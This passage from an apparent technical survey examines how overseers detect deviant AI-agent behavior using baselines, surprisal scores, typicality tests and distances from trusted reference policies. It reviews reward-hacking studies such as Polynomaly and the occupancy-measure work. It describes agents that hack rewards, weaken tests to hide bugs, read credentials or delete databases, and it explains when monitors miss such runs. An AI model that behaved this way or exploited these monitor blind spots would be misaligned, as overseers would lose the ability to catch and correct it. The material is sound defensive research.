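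The detector flagged 92% and 86% of the trajectories in two outside collections of real failures and attacks. But neither collection includes normal trajectories, so the detector may have flagged these only because they came from an unfamiliar source. It also did worse on longer trajectories, with an F1 of 0.96 for those of two to five steps and 0.87 for those of 11 or more. The coding runs in the earlier example are longer still, averaging 47 actions.

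### Goals and peers as baselines

The overseer can also model what the agent is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behavior to infer a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to each situation or action. Min-hwan Oh and Garud Iyengar's 2019 anomaly detection method infers the reward function that best explains an agent's past actions, then flags new actions that earn little under it. Two routes to the same result can both look normal, so the method suits agents that vary their steps. But many reward functions fit the same record. One that values fixing bugs and one that values passing tests would fit equally well until the agent had a chance to cheat on a test. An AI agent's goal also changes with every task, so the overseer would have to infer something more lasting, such as a habit of staying within the project.

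An overseer without a long record can give the same task to several agents and look for the one that behaves differently. This comparison accounts for the difficulty of the task. Mehta did something similar with repeated runs of one agent. For three of the four models, the answer was right 87% to 88% of the time when three runs agreed on it, compared with 74% to 82% for a single run. But the three runs agreed on only 54% to 62% of the questions, so an overseer who reviewed every disagreement would have to review around 40% of tasks. Running each task three times also triples the cost, and requires a copy of the environment if the task involves sending emails or deleting files. A poisoned document that all the peers read could make them all misbehave in the same way.

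Yagubyan suggests a version that takes less work, in which developers run the agent several times on each type of task, keep a reference sequence, and compare only the first two tool calls of each new run with it. In Yagubyan's office tasks, 60% of first differences between runs appeared within those two steps. But early differences may mean little. In Mehta's experiment, agreement at the second step predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 49% to 60%, which is close to chance. The check would also miss deviant behavior that starts after the second tool call.

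### How much normal runs vary

Whichever summary of the runs the overseer uses, it has to measure how much that summary varies between normal runs, because a deviation smaller than that variation is hard to see. Mehta ran four models five times each on 50 coding tasks. The standard deviation of the number of steps was 18% of the mean for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% for GPT-5, 47% for Gemini 3 Pro and 69% for Llama 3.1 70B. If the overseer sets a limit two standard deviations above the mean, Claude's limit is about 72 steps against a mean of 53. Llama's is about 66 against a mean of 28, so a deviant Llama run could be twice the mean length without exceeding the limit.

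Exact sequences of steps vary even more. On Mehta's question-answering task, two Claude runs on the same question agreed 74% of the time at the second step, and two Llama runs agreed 13% of the time at the third. A monitor that compared each run with a single earlier one would therefore flag about a quarter of normal Claude runs at the second step and 87% of normal Llama runs at the third. The wording of final answers is no better as a baseline, since fewer than 5% of Yagubyan's matched exactly.

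Results also vary between runs, which limits baselines that describe outcomes. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding agent solved 34% of bugs in an average run but only 16% in all five runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not consistently reduce the spread in success rates. Training may help more. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* reports that rewarding an agent for consistency significantly reduced the variation in its behavior, which should make a baseline tighter.

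Measuring this variation takes many repeated runs. Yagubyan used ten per task, found the resulting consistency scores only moderately stable, and recommends at least 30. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, used 52 runs of a single task for each setup.

The overseer should also test the baseline on tasks that were not used to build it. Zavrak found that a classifier had an AUROC of 90% on tasks that appeared in its training data but 64% on new tasks, because it had learned which tools went with which task. Testing a baseline only on familiar tasks carries a similar risk. Normal runs of those tasks will fit the baseline well, so the test will underestimate how many false alarms new tasks cause.

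### When the record already contains misbehavior

Runs presumed normal may include unnoticed deviant ones, and their effect depends on the type of baseline. In the table of Forrest and colleagues, a pair of calls is normal if it has occurred even once, so a single unnoticed attack makes every pair it contained count as normal from then on. TraceAegis's record of relations between tools has the same weakness, since new data can add relations but never remove them. Its written rules are less vulnerable, because Liu and colleagues instruct the language model to keep conditions that appear in most cases and drop the outliers.

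A few deviant runs in the records barely change the average count, but they can make an alarm much less sensitive if the overseer sets it from the spread of recorded runs. Suppose 1% of the coding agent's recorded runs are deviant and read credential files in 3% of their actions instead of the normal 0.5%. The average rises only to 0.525%. But suppose the overseer sets the alarm at the number of reads that only 0.5% of recorded runs reach. The deviant runs have most of the highest counts, so with 500 actions per run, the alarm has to move from 8 reads to 16, and it catches about 43% of deviant runs instead of 98%.

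Deviant runs in the record limit how many similar runs the alarm can catch. If a share c of the recorded runs is deviant and the overseer sets the alarm to flag a share α of the record, the alarm can detect at most α/c of similar deviant runs, however good the score is. If the alarm flags 0.5% of the record, this limit is 50% when 1% of the recorded runs are deviant and 5% when 10% are.

One way to reduce the number of deviant runs in the record is to generate the runs under controlled conditions. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) collected normal behavior from both scripted and live use. Scripted runs with trusted tools and documents contain no outside attacks, but they leave out some of the variety of real work, so a baseline built from them will raise more false alarms later. Another way is to score the recorded runs against one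 another, inspect the strangest by hand, remove any deviant ones and rebuild the baseline.

That second remedy, comparing runs with one another, will not expose common misbehavior, such as the coding agent often weakening tests to hide bugs. Mehta found that each model gave consistently wrong answers on 5.5% to 10% of questions. An overseer can estimate how much of the record is deviant by reviewing a random sample of runs. If none of 600 randomly chosen runs is deviant, the overseer can be 95% confident that less than 0.5% of the record is, provided the reviewers can recognize deviant behavior.

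## Scoring how surprising an action is

Once the overseer has a baseline q, it needs to score how badly each new action a fits. The obvious score is the action's surprisal, −ln q(a), measured here in nats. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses a version of this score to find attacks in system logs. A language model trained on normal logs processes each new entry in the context of earlier ones, and the detector flags the entry if its perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, exceeds a threshold. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

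Raw surprisal gives ordinary actions high scores when the agent has many plausible options. If the baseline gives each of the coding agent's twenty tools a probability of 5%, every choice scores 3.0 nats, so the score can't distinguish between them. If the agent has just finished an edit, and the baseline gives running the tests 99% and sending a web request 1%, the web request scores 4.6 nats, which is rightly higher. But if the agent has to open one of 200 equally likely files, whichever file it opens scores 5.3 nats. An alarm set at 5 nats would go off for any of those files but not for the web request.

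In *Satisficing Mentalizing*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) recorded 687 routes that people took through on-screen mazes and predicted each step with models of what the person knew and wanted. When two steps are equally good, neither can have a probability above 50%, so even someone who navigates perfectly keeps accumulating surprisal. The software re-evaluated its choice of model whenever total surprisal passed a limit. This happened more often in mazes with longer routes, partly because the total almost always rises with each step.

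### Subtracting the surprisal that the baseline expects

The simplest correction is to subtract the baseline's entropy, H(q):

excess surprisal = −ln q(a) − H(q).

Each of the twenty tools and each of the 200 files now scores zero. After the edit, the entropy is only 0.06 nats, so the web request still scores 4.55. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) looks for a similar quantity inside language models, namely how surprising a token was relative to the model's uncertainty at that point.

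Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, subtract the surprisal of the most likely outcome instead. They work at the self-driving car company Waymo and wanted a score that is zero when another driver does the most expected thing. Their measure, residual information, is

ln(q_max / q(a)),

where q_max is the probability of the most likely action. In two recorded traffic events, it peaked when a car suddenly cut in and when another braked hard during a turn. Pöppel and Kopp tried ln(1 + q_max − q(a)), which is also zero for the most likely action. It can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so an action with a probability of 1% scores almost the same as one with a probability of one in a million.

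| Action | Raw surprisal | Excess surprisal | Residual information | Pöppel and Kopp's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 equally likely tools | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of 200 equally likely files | 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1% action where another has 99% | 4.6 | 4.55 | 4.6 | 0.68 |
| One of 19 tools that share 50% equally, where another has 50% | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.39 |

Subtracting the entropy is usually better, as the last row shows. A normal agent picks one of those 19 tools half the time, and residual information scores each of those picks at 2.9 nats. Excess surprisal scores them at +1.5 and picks of the favorite at −1.5, so a normal agent averages zero.

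That average is zero only if the baseline's probabilities are right. With the earlier miscalibrated baseline, which gave installing a package a probability of 1% instead of 10%, a normal agent's excess surprisal averages 0.41 nats per step. Both corrections also need more than the probability of the action taken. In *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) object that finding the most likely outcome presupposes an all-knowing oracle. That seems too strong when the agent chooses from a list of twenty tools, because the overseer can read q_max off the baseline. But finding the most likely command among all possible strings of text is hard.

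Researchers who study surprise in the brain have proposed many other scores. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 of them and groups them by what they measure: the mismatch between prediction and observation, the probability that the environment has changed, the effect of confidence, or the change in belief. Some of the 18 are interchangeable for an overseer. For example, 1 − q(a) rises whenever −ln q(a) does, so alarms based on either score can flag the same actions.

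Scores that measure how much an action changes the overseer's beliefs work poorly when the overseer has a long record. Suppose 50 of 10,000 recorded actions were credential reads. One more read moves the estimated rate only from 0.500% to 0.510%, so it gets a very low score. Wang and colleagues describe such a score as becoming stubborn as data accumulates.

### Comparing with a second model

Bayes factor surprise, one of the 18 definitions of surprise in Modirshanechi and colleagues' paper, divides the probability of an observation under a prior model by its probability under the current one. An overseer can adapt this by replacing the prior model with a generic model r, such as one fitted to many different agents, and scoring each action by ln(r(a)/q(a)), where q is the model of this agent. The score is high when an action is improbable for this agent but fairly ordinary for others. If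 both models give each of 200 files the same chance of being opened, the score is zero whichever file the agent opens.

The generic model helps only if it captures which outcomes are more likely. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that if it gives every outcome the same probability, the ratio ranks observations exactly as raw surprisal does. The ratio can also miss an action that no agent normally takes. For example, if both models assign a probability of one in a million to sending a deployment key to an outside address, that action scores zero.

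Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, tried a similar comparison on the results an agent's tools return. They took tasks from a simulated retail help desk and altered one tool result in each, either replacing it with an error message or falsifying one field. The language model Qwen3-8B then scored the result twice, once given only the tool's format and once given the whole conversation so far.

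The error message was more surprising than the true result in all 53 cases, even when the model had information only about the format. A false payment identifier was harder to spot because it had a valid format. The gap between the two scores moved in the expected direction in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct identifier had appeared earlier in the conversation, and in none of the other six. When the researchers falsified an order's status, the gap rose in 26 of 46 cases, about as often as expected by chance. The comparison thus worked when the model could check a value against an earlier one, but it was unreliable when finding the contradiction took some reasoning.

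The error messages also made the next tool result more surprising in all 51 cases where there was a next result, even though that result was correct. An overseer who scores events in context should therefore expect one ordinary failure to raise the scores of the normal events that follow.

### Runs that are too predictable

Wang and colleagues criticize the usual surprise measures for having a threshold only at the high end. Such a threshold can miss an agent stuck in a loop. Suppose the baseline assigns a probability of 60% to reading a file, 25% to editing, 14% to running tests and 1% to everything else, regardless of what came before. Normal runs average 0.97 nats of surprisal per action. An agent that only rereads the same file averages 0.51, the lowest possible value, so an alarm for high surprisal will never catch it. Yet under the baseline, the probability of 50 reads in a row is less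 than one in a hundred billion.

The reason is that average surprisal mixes two things. If the agent picks its actions from a distribution p, its average surprisal under the baseline q is

H(p) + D(p‖q),

the agent's own entropy plus its divergence from the baseline. The normal agent has 0.97 nats of entropy and no divergence. The looping agent has no entropy and 0.51 nats of divergence, so it scores lower even though it is the one that has departed from the baseline.

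*mini-psych-agent* (2026) describes the same effect in a test of how closely language-model agents behave like people. The test scores agents' choices in psychological tasks by how probable they are under a neural network trained on human choices. An agent that always makes the most common human choice can score better than one that varies its choices as people do.

A typicality test deals with this by asking whether a run's average surprisal is close to the expected value, in either direction. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give the condition for N independent observations, which in the notation used here is

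| −(1/N) Σ ln q(aₙ) − H(q) | ≤ ε,

where ε is the deviation that the overseer will tolerate. For the example baseline, the average over 50 actions has a standard deviation of about 0.09 nats. The looping agent is almost five standard deviations below the mean, so a two-sided test would easily catch it. For a real agent, whose options change from step to step, the overseer can replace H(q) with the average surprisal measured on fresh normal runs. This also corrects for a constant error in the baseline's probabilities.

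A run can pass the typicality test even if it is very unusual, because common actions offset rare ones in the average. If the agent reads a file 44 times and takes six actions from the 1% category, its average surprise is 1.00 nats, which is almost exactly normal. But only about one normal run in 90,000 has six or more such actions. The overseer should therefore look at the individual scores as well as their average.

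### How the choice of vocabulary changes the score

Although these scores are meant to improve as the baseline does, Le Lan and Dinh show that for continuous data, even a perfect model of normal behavior does not guarantee that low probability identifies the anomalies. A continuous quantity, such as the time a command takes, has a probability density (the probability per unit of the quantity), which depends on how the overseer records the quantity.

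Suppose the probability density of a command's running time is 0.1 per second at 1 second and 0.002 per second at 100 seconds, so a 1-second command looks 50 times as normal as a 100-second one. The overseer then starts recording the natural logarithm of the time instead. If x has density p(x) and f is invertible, then z = f(x) has density p(x)/|f′(x)|. For the natural logarithm, this multiplies each density by the time in seconds, giving 0.1 for the 1-second command and 0.2 for the 100-second one. The 100-second command now looks twice as normal as the 1-second one, although the recorded information is equivalent.

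Le Lan and Dinh argue that if an anomaly detector has unlimited data and a perfect model, re-encoding the data should not change which points it flags. They prove that density-based detectors can fail this requirement. Under mild conditions, some re-encoding gives every point the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish outliers from normal points. Another can give the points almost any chosen densities, including ones that reverse the original ranking. With two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

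Residual information has the same problem. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues designed it partly to avoid surprisal's dependence on the width of the bins used for continuous quantities, and it does avoid that. But it still compares densities at two different points, and taking the logarithm of the quantity changes their ratio, as it did for the two commands.

An agent's action log is mostly discrete, and renaming a tool does not change its probability. But the level of detail in the log can have the same effect as a change of coordinates. Suppose the project in the example baseline has 600 files, and the agent is equally likely to read any of them. If the log records only "read", a read scores 0.51 nats and an action from the 1% category scores 4.6. If the log also records which file the agent read, each read has a probability of 0.1% and scores 6.9, so it ranks as more surprising than the rare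 action. Subtracting the entropy does not change this ranking, because it lowers both scores by the same amount.

Language models assign probabilities to tokens rather than directly to actions. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) points out that perplexity has no universal scale and depends on the tokenizer, the vocabulary and the subject matter. An overseer therefore cannot reuse one model's alarm level with another. Different strings can also represent the same action, such as two ways of writing a command. According to *mini-psych-agent*, calculating an action's probability generally requires adding up the probabilities of all the strings and lines of reasoning that lead to it.

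An overseer can respond by choosing the vocabulary deliberately. Le Lan and Dinh accept detectors that use the probabilities of discrete categories, because whoever defines the categories is openly adding prior knowledge. An overseer who gives credential files their own category and groups the other 600 files together is stating which differences matter. This approach seems right for agent monitoring. The proofs don't show that surprisal fails on any particular log, but they do mean that when it works, it works partly because of the choice of vocabulary.

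Another reply is to score actions by the ratio of two models' densities, which Le Lan and Dinh recommend because re-encoding changes both densities by the same factor. Suppose a generic model assigns 50% to reads, spread over the same 600 files, and 5% to the category to which the baseline assigns 1%. A read then scores −0.18 and the rare action 1.6, whether or not the log records file names. But to choose the second model, the overseer has to guess what anomalies look like. Le Lan and Dinh cite a result showing that no test can do better than chance against a completely unspecified kind of outlier.

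Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much the argument explains. Image models trained on one set of photographs have failed to recognize pictures from a very different set as outliers. Le Lan and Dinh cite work that attributes such failures to errors in the models, on the assumption that normal data and outliers never overlap. They doubt this assumption, since even slight random noise in the images would make the two overlap. The assumption is clearly doubtful for agents, because a theft can consist entirely of commands that also appear in normal runs.

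### From surprise to risk

Even a well-corrected score only measures how unusual an action is. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, build this limitation into their design for monitoring a deployed AI system. CENTRY treats the system as a black box and predicts its next interaction, meaning both what the system receives and what it does. After the interaction, it computes the surprise as

−ln p(interaction | earlier interactions and interventions).

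This is raw surprisal, so it rises when the system has a free choice between actions. It also rises when a user makes an odd request, even if the system responds normally. Banerjee and Raju also define an ideal version, the KL divergence of the true distribution from the predicted one. This would be zero for a free choice if the monitor had predicted the probabilities correctly, but the monitor cannot compute it because the true distribution is unknown.

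Banerjee and Raju write that surprise is "not itself a risk label", since an unexpected interaction may be harmless and a harmful one may be statistically ordinary. CENTRY uses high surprise only as a reason to investigate further. It bases its decisions on estimates of the risk from the system's datasets, hardware and models. It updates these estimates after every interaction, surprising or not, and turns each into a rating between 0 and 1. A learned policy uses the ratings to choose an intervention, such as restricting a dataset, reducing the computing budget or switching to a safer model. Surprise still affects these choices indirectly, because CENTRY trains the policy partly to keep expected future surprise low.

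The hard part is then estimating the risks. CENTRY can learn to connect behavior with its causes from a database of past cases, including controlled experiments, staged attacks and audits. Banerjee and Raju expect that this database may be small at first. They support the design with an illustrative example and with mathematical guarantees that hold only under stated assumptions, such as well-calibrated estimates.

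### Tests on language-model agents

Few published experiments score the actions of language-model agents by their probability under another model. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2026) reports one of the closest. It compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for completing tasks over many steps. Both versions worked on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and the researchers scored each version's actions by their probability under the original model.

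The trained agent's actions had an average surprisal of 12.20, compared with 10.25 for the original model's actions, and the two distributions overlapped substantially. An overseer who used the original model as a baseline could therefore rarely tell from a single action which version was running. The difference was much larger over whole successful runs, where the log-ratio of a run's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original reached about 228 for the trained agent's runs and 26 for the original's.

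The ratio is somewhat inconvenient because it covers the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions and requires token probabilities from both models. Runs drawn from the original model should also have a negative log-ratio on average, so the figure of 26 is unexpected. A likely explanation is that Zhu and colleagues included only successful runs, which tend to resemble the trained agent's. If so, zero would be a poor alarm threshold. The researchers were studying what training improves, so they did not measure detection or false-alarm rates, and the trained agent was not deviant.

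When an action's score is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, a long command tends to score higher than a short one. Averaging over tokens removes this effect but can hide a single surprising token. Suppose a command has 20 tokens, one of which is an outside address with a surprisal of 8 nats, and the rest have 0.1 nats each. The average is about 0.5 nats. *TRACER* (2026) averages only over tokens that carry content, because punctuation and other structural tokens dilute the signal. If three of the 20 tokens carry content, including the address, the average rises to about 2.7 nats.

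The correction for free choice matters less when the agent's next action is easy to predict. At the point where Xu and colleagues altered the tool results, the median entropy of the help-desk agent's next choice among 17 actions was 0.005 nats when the result was genuine, out of a maximum of 2.83. When the next tool is that predictable, raw surprisal works about as well as the corrected versions. Coding agents usually have more freedom, and even the help-desk figure covers only the choice of tool, not its arguments.

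A baseline may also give inaccurate probabilities in situations absent from its training data. *mini-psych-agent* notes that its network predicts new people's choices well but may not do so after a series of choices that no person would make. A deviant agent can create the same problem for its overseer, since its first few unusual actions may lead to a situation that never occurs in normal runs.

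## Measuring distance from a trusted reference policy

A baseline fitted to past runs provides little information about situations those runs never reached. A second agent can partly make up for this. Its policy, the reference policy, should be one that people have checked and found acceptable, even if it is not the best at the task. In each situation the monitored agent reaches, the overseer compares the probabilities the two policies assign to each possible action. This comparison uses both full distributions, whereas surprisal depends only on the probability of the action the agent took. An agent that opens one of 200 files uniformly at random is therefore at zero distance from a reference policy that does the same.

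KL divergence is awkward for this purpose. It depends on which distribution comes first, and it is infinite if the monitored agent might do something that the reference policy never does. Two other measures avoid both problems. Let P be the monitored agent's distribution over actions, Q the reference policy's, and M = ½(P + Q) their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M),

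and the Hellinger distance, in its squared form, is

H²(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))².

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (with base-2 logarithms) and the squared Hellinger distance are both 0 when the two policies' action distributions match and 1 when they have no action in common. Suppose that after an edit, the reference policy runs the tests 90% of the time and otherwise stops, while the monitored agent does each half the time. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then 0.15 and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.11. The overseer combines the distances from all the steps into one score, for example by taking their mean.

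### The Polynomaly benchmark

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built a benchmark called Polynomaly to test this method. They were studying reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the proxy reward it trains on but badly on the true reward, which measures what its designers want. In one of their simulators, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the agent controls some of them. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, while one proxy reward is higher when average speed is higher. Agents with small neural networks merged by slightly slowing the other traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the highway fast but left the passengers stuck. The change came abruptly as the networks grew, so the researchers wanted a detector that could catch it without access to the true reward.

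Polynomaly has four traffic tasks and one in a pandemic simulator, where the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of COVID-19 restrictions. For each task, the researchers trained agents of different sizes on a flawed proxy reward. One researcher labelled each agent acceptable or problematic by its true reward and left out the ambiguous ones. The reference policy was a small or medium-sized agent, since these tended to do reasonably well without hacking. The detectors measured each agent's distance from the reference over 5 runs in traffic or 32 in the pandemic, and took either the mean or the range (the largest distance minus the smallest). The last three columns of the table give the AUROC:

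| Task and flaw in the proxy reward | Acceptable agents | Problematic agents | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 3 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 7 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 16 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 3 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
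| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 7 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector's AUROC fell below 60% on at least one task. On the COVID-19 task, the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence did slightly worse than chance, while the range of the Hellinger distance did well. This is possibly because the problematic agents there differ from the reference mainly at a few moments, such as when they impose restrictions before infections visibly rise, and an average over 200 steps hides this. But an overseer would not have known in advance which summary to use. The samples are also tiny, so an AUROC of 88.9% on the bottleneck task means only that the detector ranked 24 of 27 pairs correctly.

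Some later work addresses the same problem without a reference policy. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) looks for outliers in reward statistics, such as sudden jumps, and for drops in the correlation between proxy and true reward. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) applies Pan and colleagues' anomaly-detection framing to coding agents, but uses language models to read groups of trajectories and find the hacks.

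### Similar actions, different outcomes

Distance between action probabilities can understate or overstate how much two policies differ in their outcomes. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car on a coastal road beside a cliff. A slightly higher chance of a sharp turn toward the edge barely changes the car's action probabilities, but it can send the car over the cliff.

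The same can happen with the coding agent. Suppose that at each step the reference policy has a 0.01% chance of deleting the production database and the monitored agent has a 1% chance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is only about 0.005, yet over 50 steps the chance of a deletion is 0.5% for the reference policy and 39% for the monitored agent. But two agents that always use different but equivalent search tools have the maximum divergence of 1 whenever they search, even though the choice of tool doesn't affect the result.

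Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in some environments, a policy can lose almost all of the reference policy's true reward while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily small, and that every optimal policy has an arbitrarily large divergence. They also give the example of a simulated garden where a robot should water tomatoes but also gets a high proxy reward for standing at a sprinkler. Measured by action probabilities, a robot that heads for the sprinkler is closer to the reference policy than the robot that waters best.

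Their solution is to compare where the agents spend their time. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in situation s taking action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}].

The term in braces is 1 if the agent is in situation s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. In the garden, the reference and the best robot both spend most of their time watering, while the hacking robot mostly stands at the sprinkler, so the best robot is closer to the reference in occupancy distance than the hacking robot is.

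Occupancy distance also bounds the difference in average reward between two policies. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, that difference is at most Σ|μ₁(s, a) − μ₂(s, a)|. If the recorded situations include everything the overseer cares about, a small distance therefore means that the agent is not much worse than the reference, even if the overseer can't specify the reward function. A similar bound for action distance is weaker by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

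In a later version of the work, called *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence between the monitored agent's occupancy measure μ and the reference's μ_ref:

χ²(μ‖μ_ref) = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a))² / μ_ref(s, a).

The chi-squared divergence from the reference policy grows quickly when an agent spends time where the reference rarely goes. Suppose the reference is a human-like driver that spends 1% of its time waiting on the ramp. An agent that waits there 2% of the time has a divergence of about 0.01, and one that waits there 90% of the time has a divergence of about 80.

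### From preventing hacking to detecting it

Laidlaw and colleagues designed this distance for training, where they subtract a multiple of it from the agent's reward to discourage hacking. To test how well it also detects hacking, they divided their training runs into ten segments and checked whether the KL divergence from the reference, in occupancy or in actions, could identify the segments where the agent earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the reference. Across four simulators, occupancy distance had an AUROC of 94% to 100%, and action distance had one of 79% to 98%. The difference was largest for an agent that controls insulin doses, with 99% for occupancy and 79% for actions.

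The gap was smallest for the merging cars, at 100% against 98%. Action distance did far better here than in Polynomaly, where the three detectors scored only 53% to 71% when the proxy reward replaced commute time with speed in the same way. The tests differ in several ways, including the reference policy, which here imitated human-like driving. A good AUROC with one reference policy is weak evidence that the same distance will work well with another.

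The method for estimating occupancy distance works well for monitoring because it doesn't require action probabilities. The overseer trains a classifier to distinguish the monitored agent's situations and actions from the reference's. The classifier's average score on the monitored agent's records approximates the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. This takes many runs of both agents on similar tasks, so it is better suited to vetting a new version of an agent than to stopping a single run.

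Situations are harder to define for a language-model agent, because the situation is strictly the whole trajectory so far, which hardly ever repeats. Laidlaw and colleagues show that in the usual training of chat models from human feedback, penalizing occupancy distance is equivalent to penalizing action distance. With KL divergence, the two are also equivalent for an agent with tools if the overseer records full histories, because the tools respond in the same way to both policies and their probabilities cancel. For occupancy distance to add anything to action distance, the overseer has to describe situations coarsely, for example by which systems the agent can reach and whether the production data is intact.

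*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls anomaly detection based on simple visit frequencies "inherently insufficient" for modern language models, because their hacks have become internal strategies rather than surface quirks. This seems too strong for harms that appear in a well-chosen description of the situation, such as a new user account on a server, but it is fair for harms that don't.

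The April 2026 follow-up *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that agents trained with the occupancy penalty still entered situations that the reference never visits. The original method had trained the classifier too little to recognize these situations, and training it longer greatly reduced the time agents spent in them. In the pandemic and insulin simulators, though, the classifier found no unvisited situations for any agent, possibly because it could not pick up rare events. Missing rare events would be a serious flaw in a detector, since they are often what the overseer is looking for. More data helps only slowly, because the paper's bound on the estimation error shrinks at best with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes at least 16 times as many.

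### Better agents are also far away

Distance from the reference policy alone does not show whether an agent has improved or started misbehaving, since either change can move it far from the reference. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how much this matters in four small simulated worlds. Their reference was a checkpoint, or saved version, of the agent from earlier training in a world where hacking was impossible. They compared it with a hacking agent and a good agent trained on the true reward, and checked whether subtracting some multiple of the occupancy distance from the observed reward would rank the good agent above the other two.

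The test covered two ways of turning the agents into probabilistic policies, two divergences and four worlds, for a total of 16 combinations. In nine of these, no multiple worked for any of the ten training runs, even when it was chosen separately for each run. The hacker usually earns more observed reward than the good agent, so the penalty can put it below the good agent only if the hacker is also further from the reference. Even then, a penalty large enough to do this may also push the good agent below the reference.

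Measuring the same records more accurately may not help. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies agents trained on rewards from an automated checker. It proves that if hacks and correct answers would leave the same training record, any monitor that uses only that record flags both equally often. This limit also applies to a monitor that uses a distance computed from that record.

The overseer can recover part of the sign by also looking at measured performance. *Correlated Proxies* assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r over the situations that the reference visits. If the agent's proxy reward is g standard deviations above the reference's, its true reward is higher by at least

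(g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

standard deviations. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 4, the agent must gain more than 1.2 standard deviations on the proxy before the overseer can be sure that it has not become worse. Liu, Sun and Zheng consider the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation, and get

rg − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²).

This formula in effect discounts the part of the distance that the proxy gain explains. Both bounds cross zero at the same gain, so the same agents pass under either one. For a gain of 1.6, the older bound guarantees a true improvement of 0.50 standard deviations and the newer one guarantees 0.56.

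An agent that fails this test may still be fine, because the bounds only limit how bad things could be. If the agent ever does something that the reference never does, χ² is infinite and the bounds give no guarantee. The overseer also has to know r, and Liu, Sun and Zheng say there is no principled method of choosing its best value.

### Choosing the reference

The reference policy determines which harmless differences add to the distance, and which faults add nothing because the reference shares them.

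An earlier checkpoint of the same agent has most of the same habits, so the distance starts out small. But the distance includes everything the agent has learned since then, and it misses any misbehavior the checkpoint already had. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, trained the language model Llama-3 8B on small, harmless datasets and tested whether its outputs had changed. After only 42 training steps, they could detect the change more than half the time. Training on code was detectable even in the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

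A smaller model is less likely to find an elaborate way of cheating, which is why Pan and colleagues used one. It will probably also be worse at the task, so the distance includes the gap in skill. Choosing a smaller model from the same family reduces other differences. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family write more alike than models of the same size. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in how models choose tools. In seven of eight families, the average distance to other families was 1.8 to 3.0 times the distance within the family. The exception was a family made by applying one training recipe to three different base models. Each resulting model stayed closer to its base model than to the others in the family. Similar training can also produce shared faults, so if both models weaken tests to hide bugs, the distance will not reveal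 it.

A reference built from human records is more likely to expose faults that models share. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one reference to imitate a standard model of human driving and another to imitate a mix of real and hand-written government strategies for the pandemic. Such references are unreliable in situations the records do not cover, and a single unusual action can put the agent in one. People may also work differently from agents in many ways that do not matter.

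For a routine update to the coding agent, the earlier checkpoint seems to be the best reference because it shares most of the agent's harmless habits. It is poorly suited to finding faults the agent has had all along, which require comparison with a human record or a model with different training.

### When the overseer can only sample outputs

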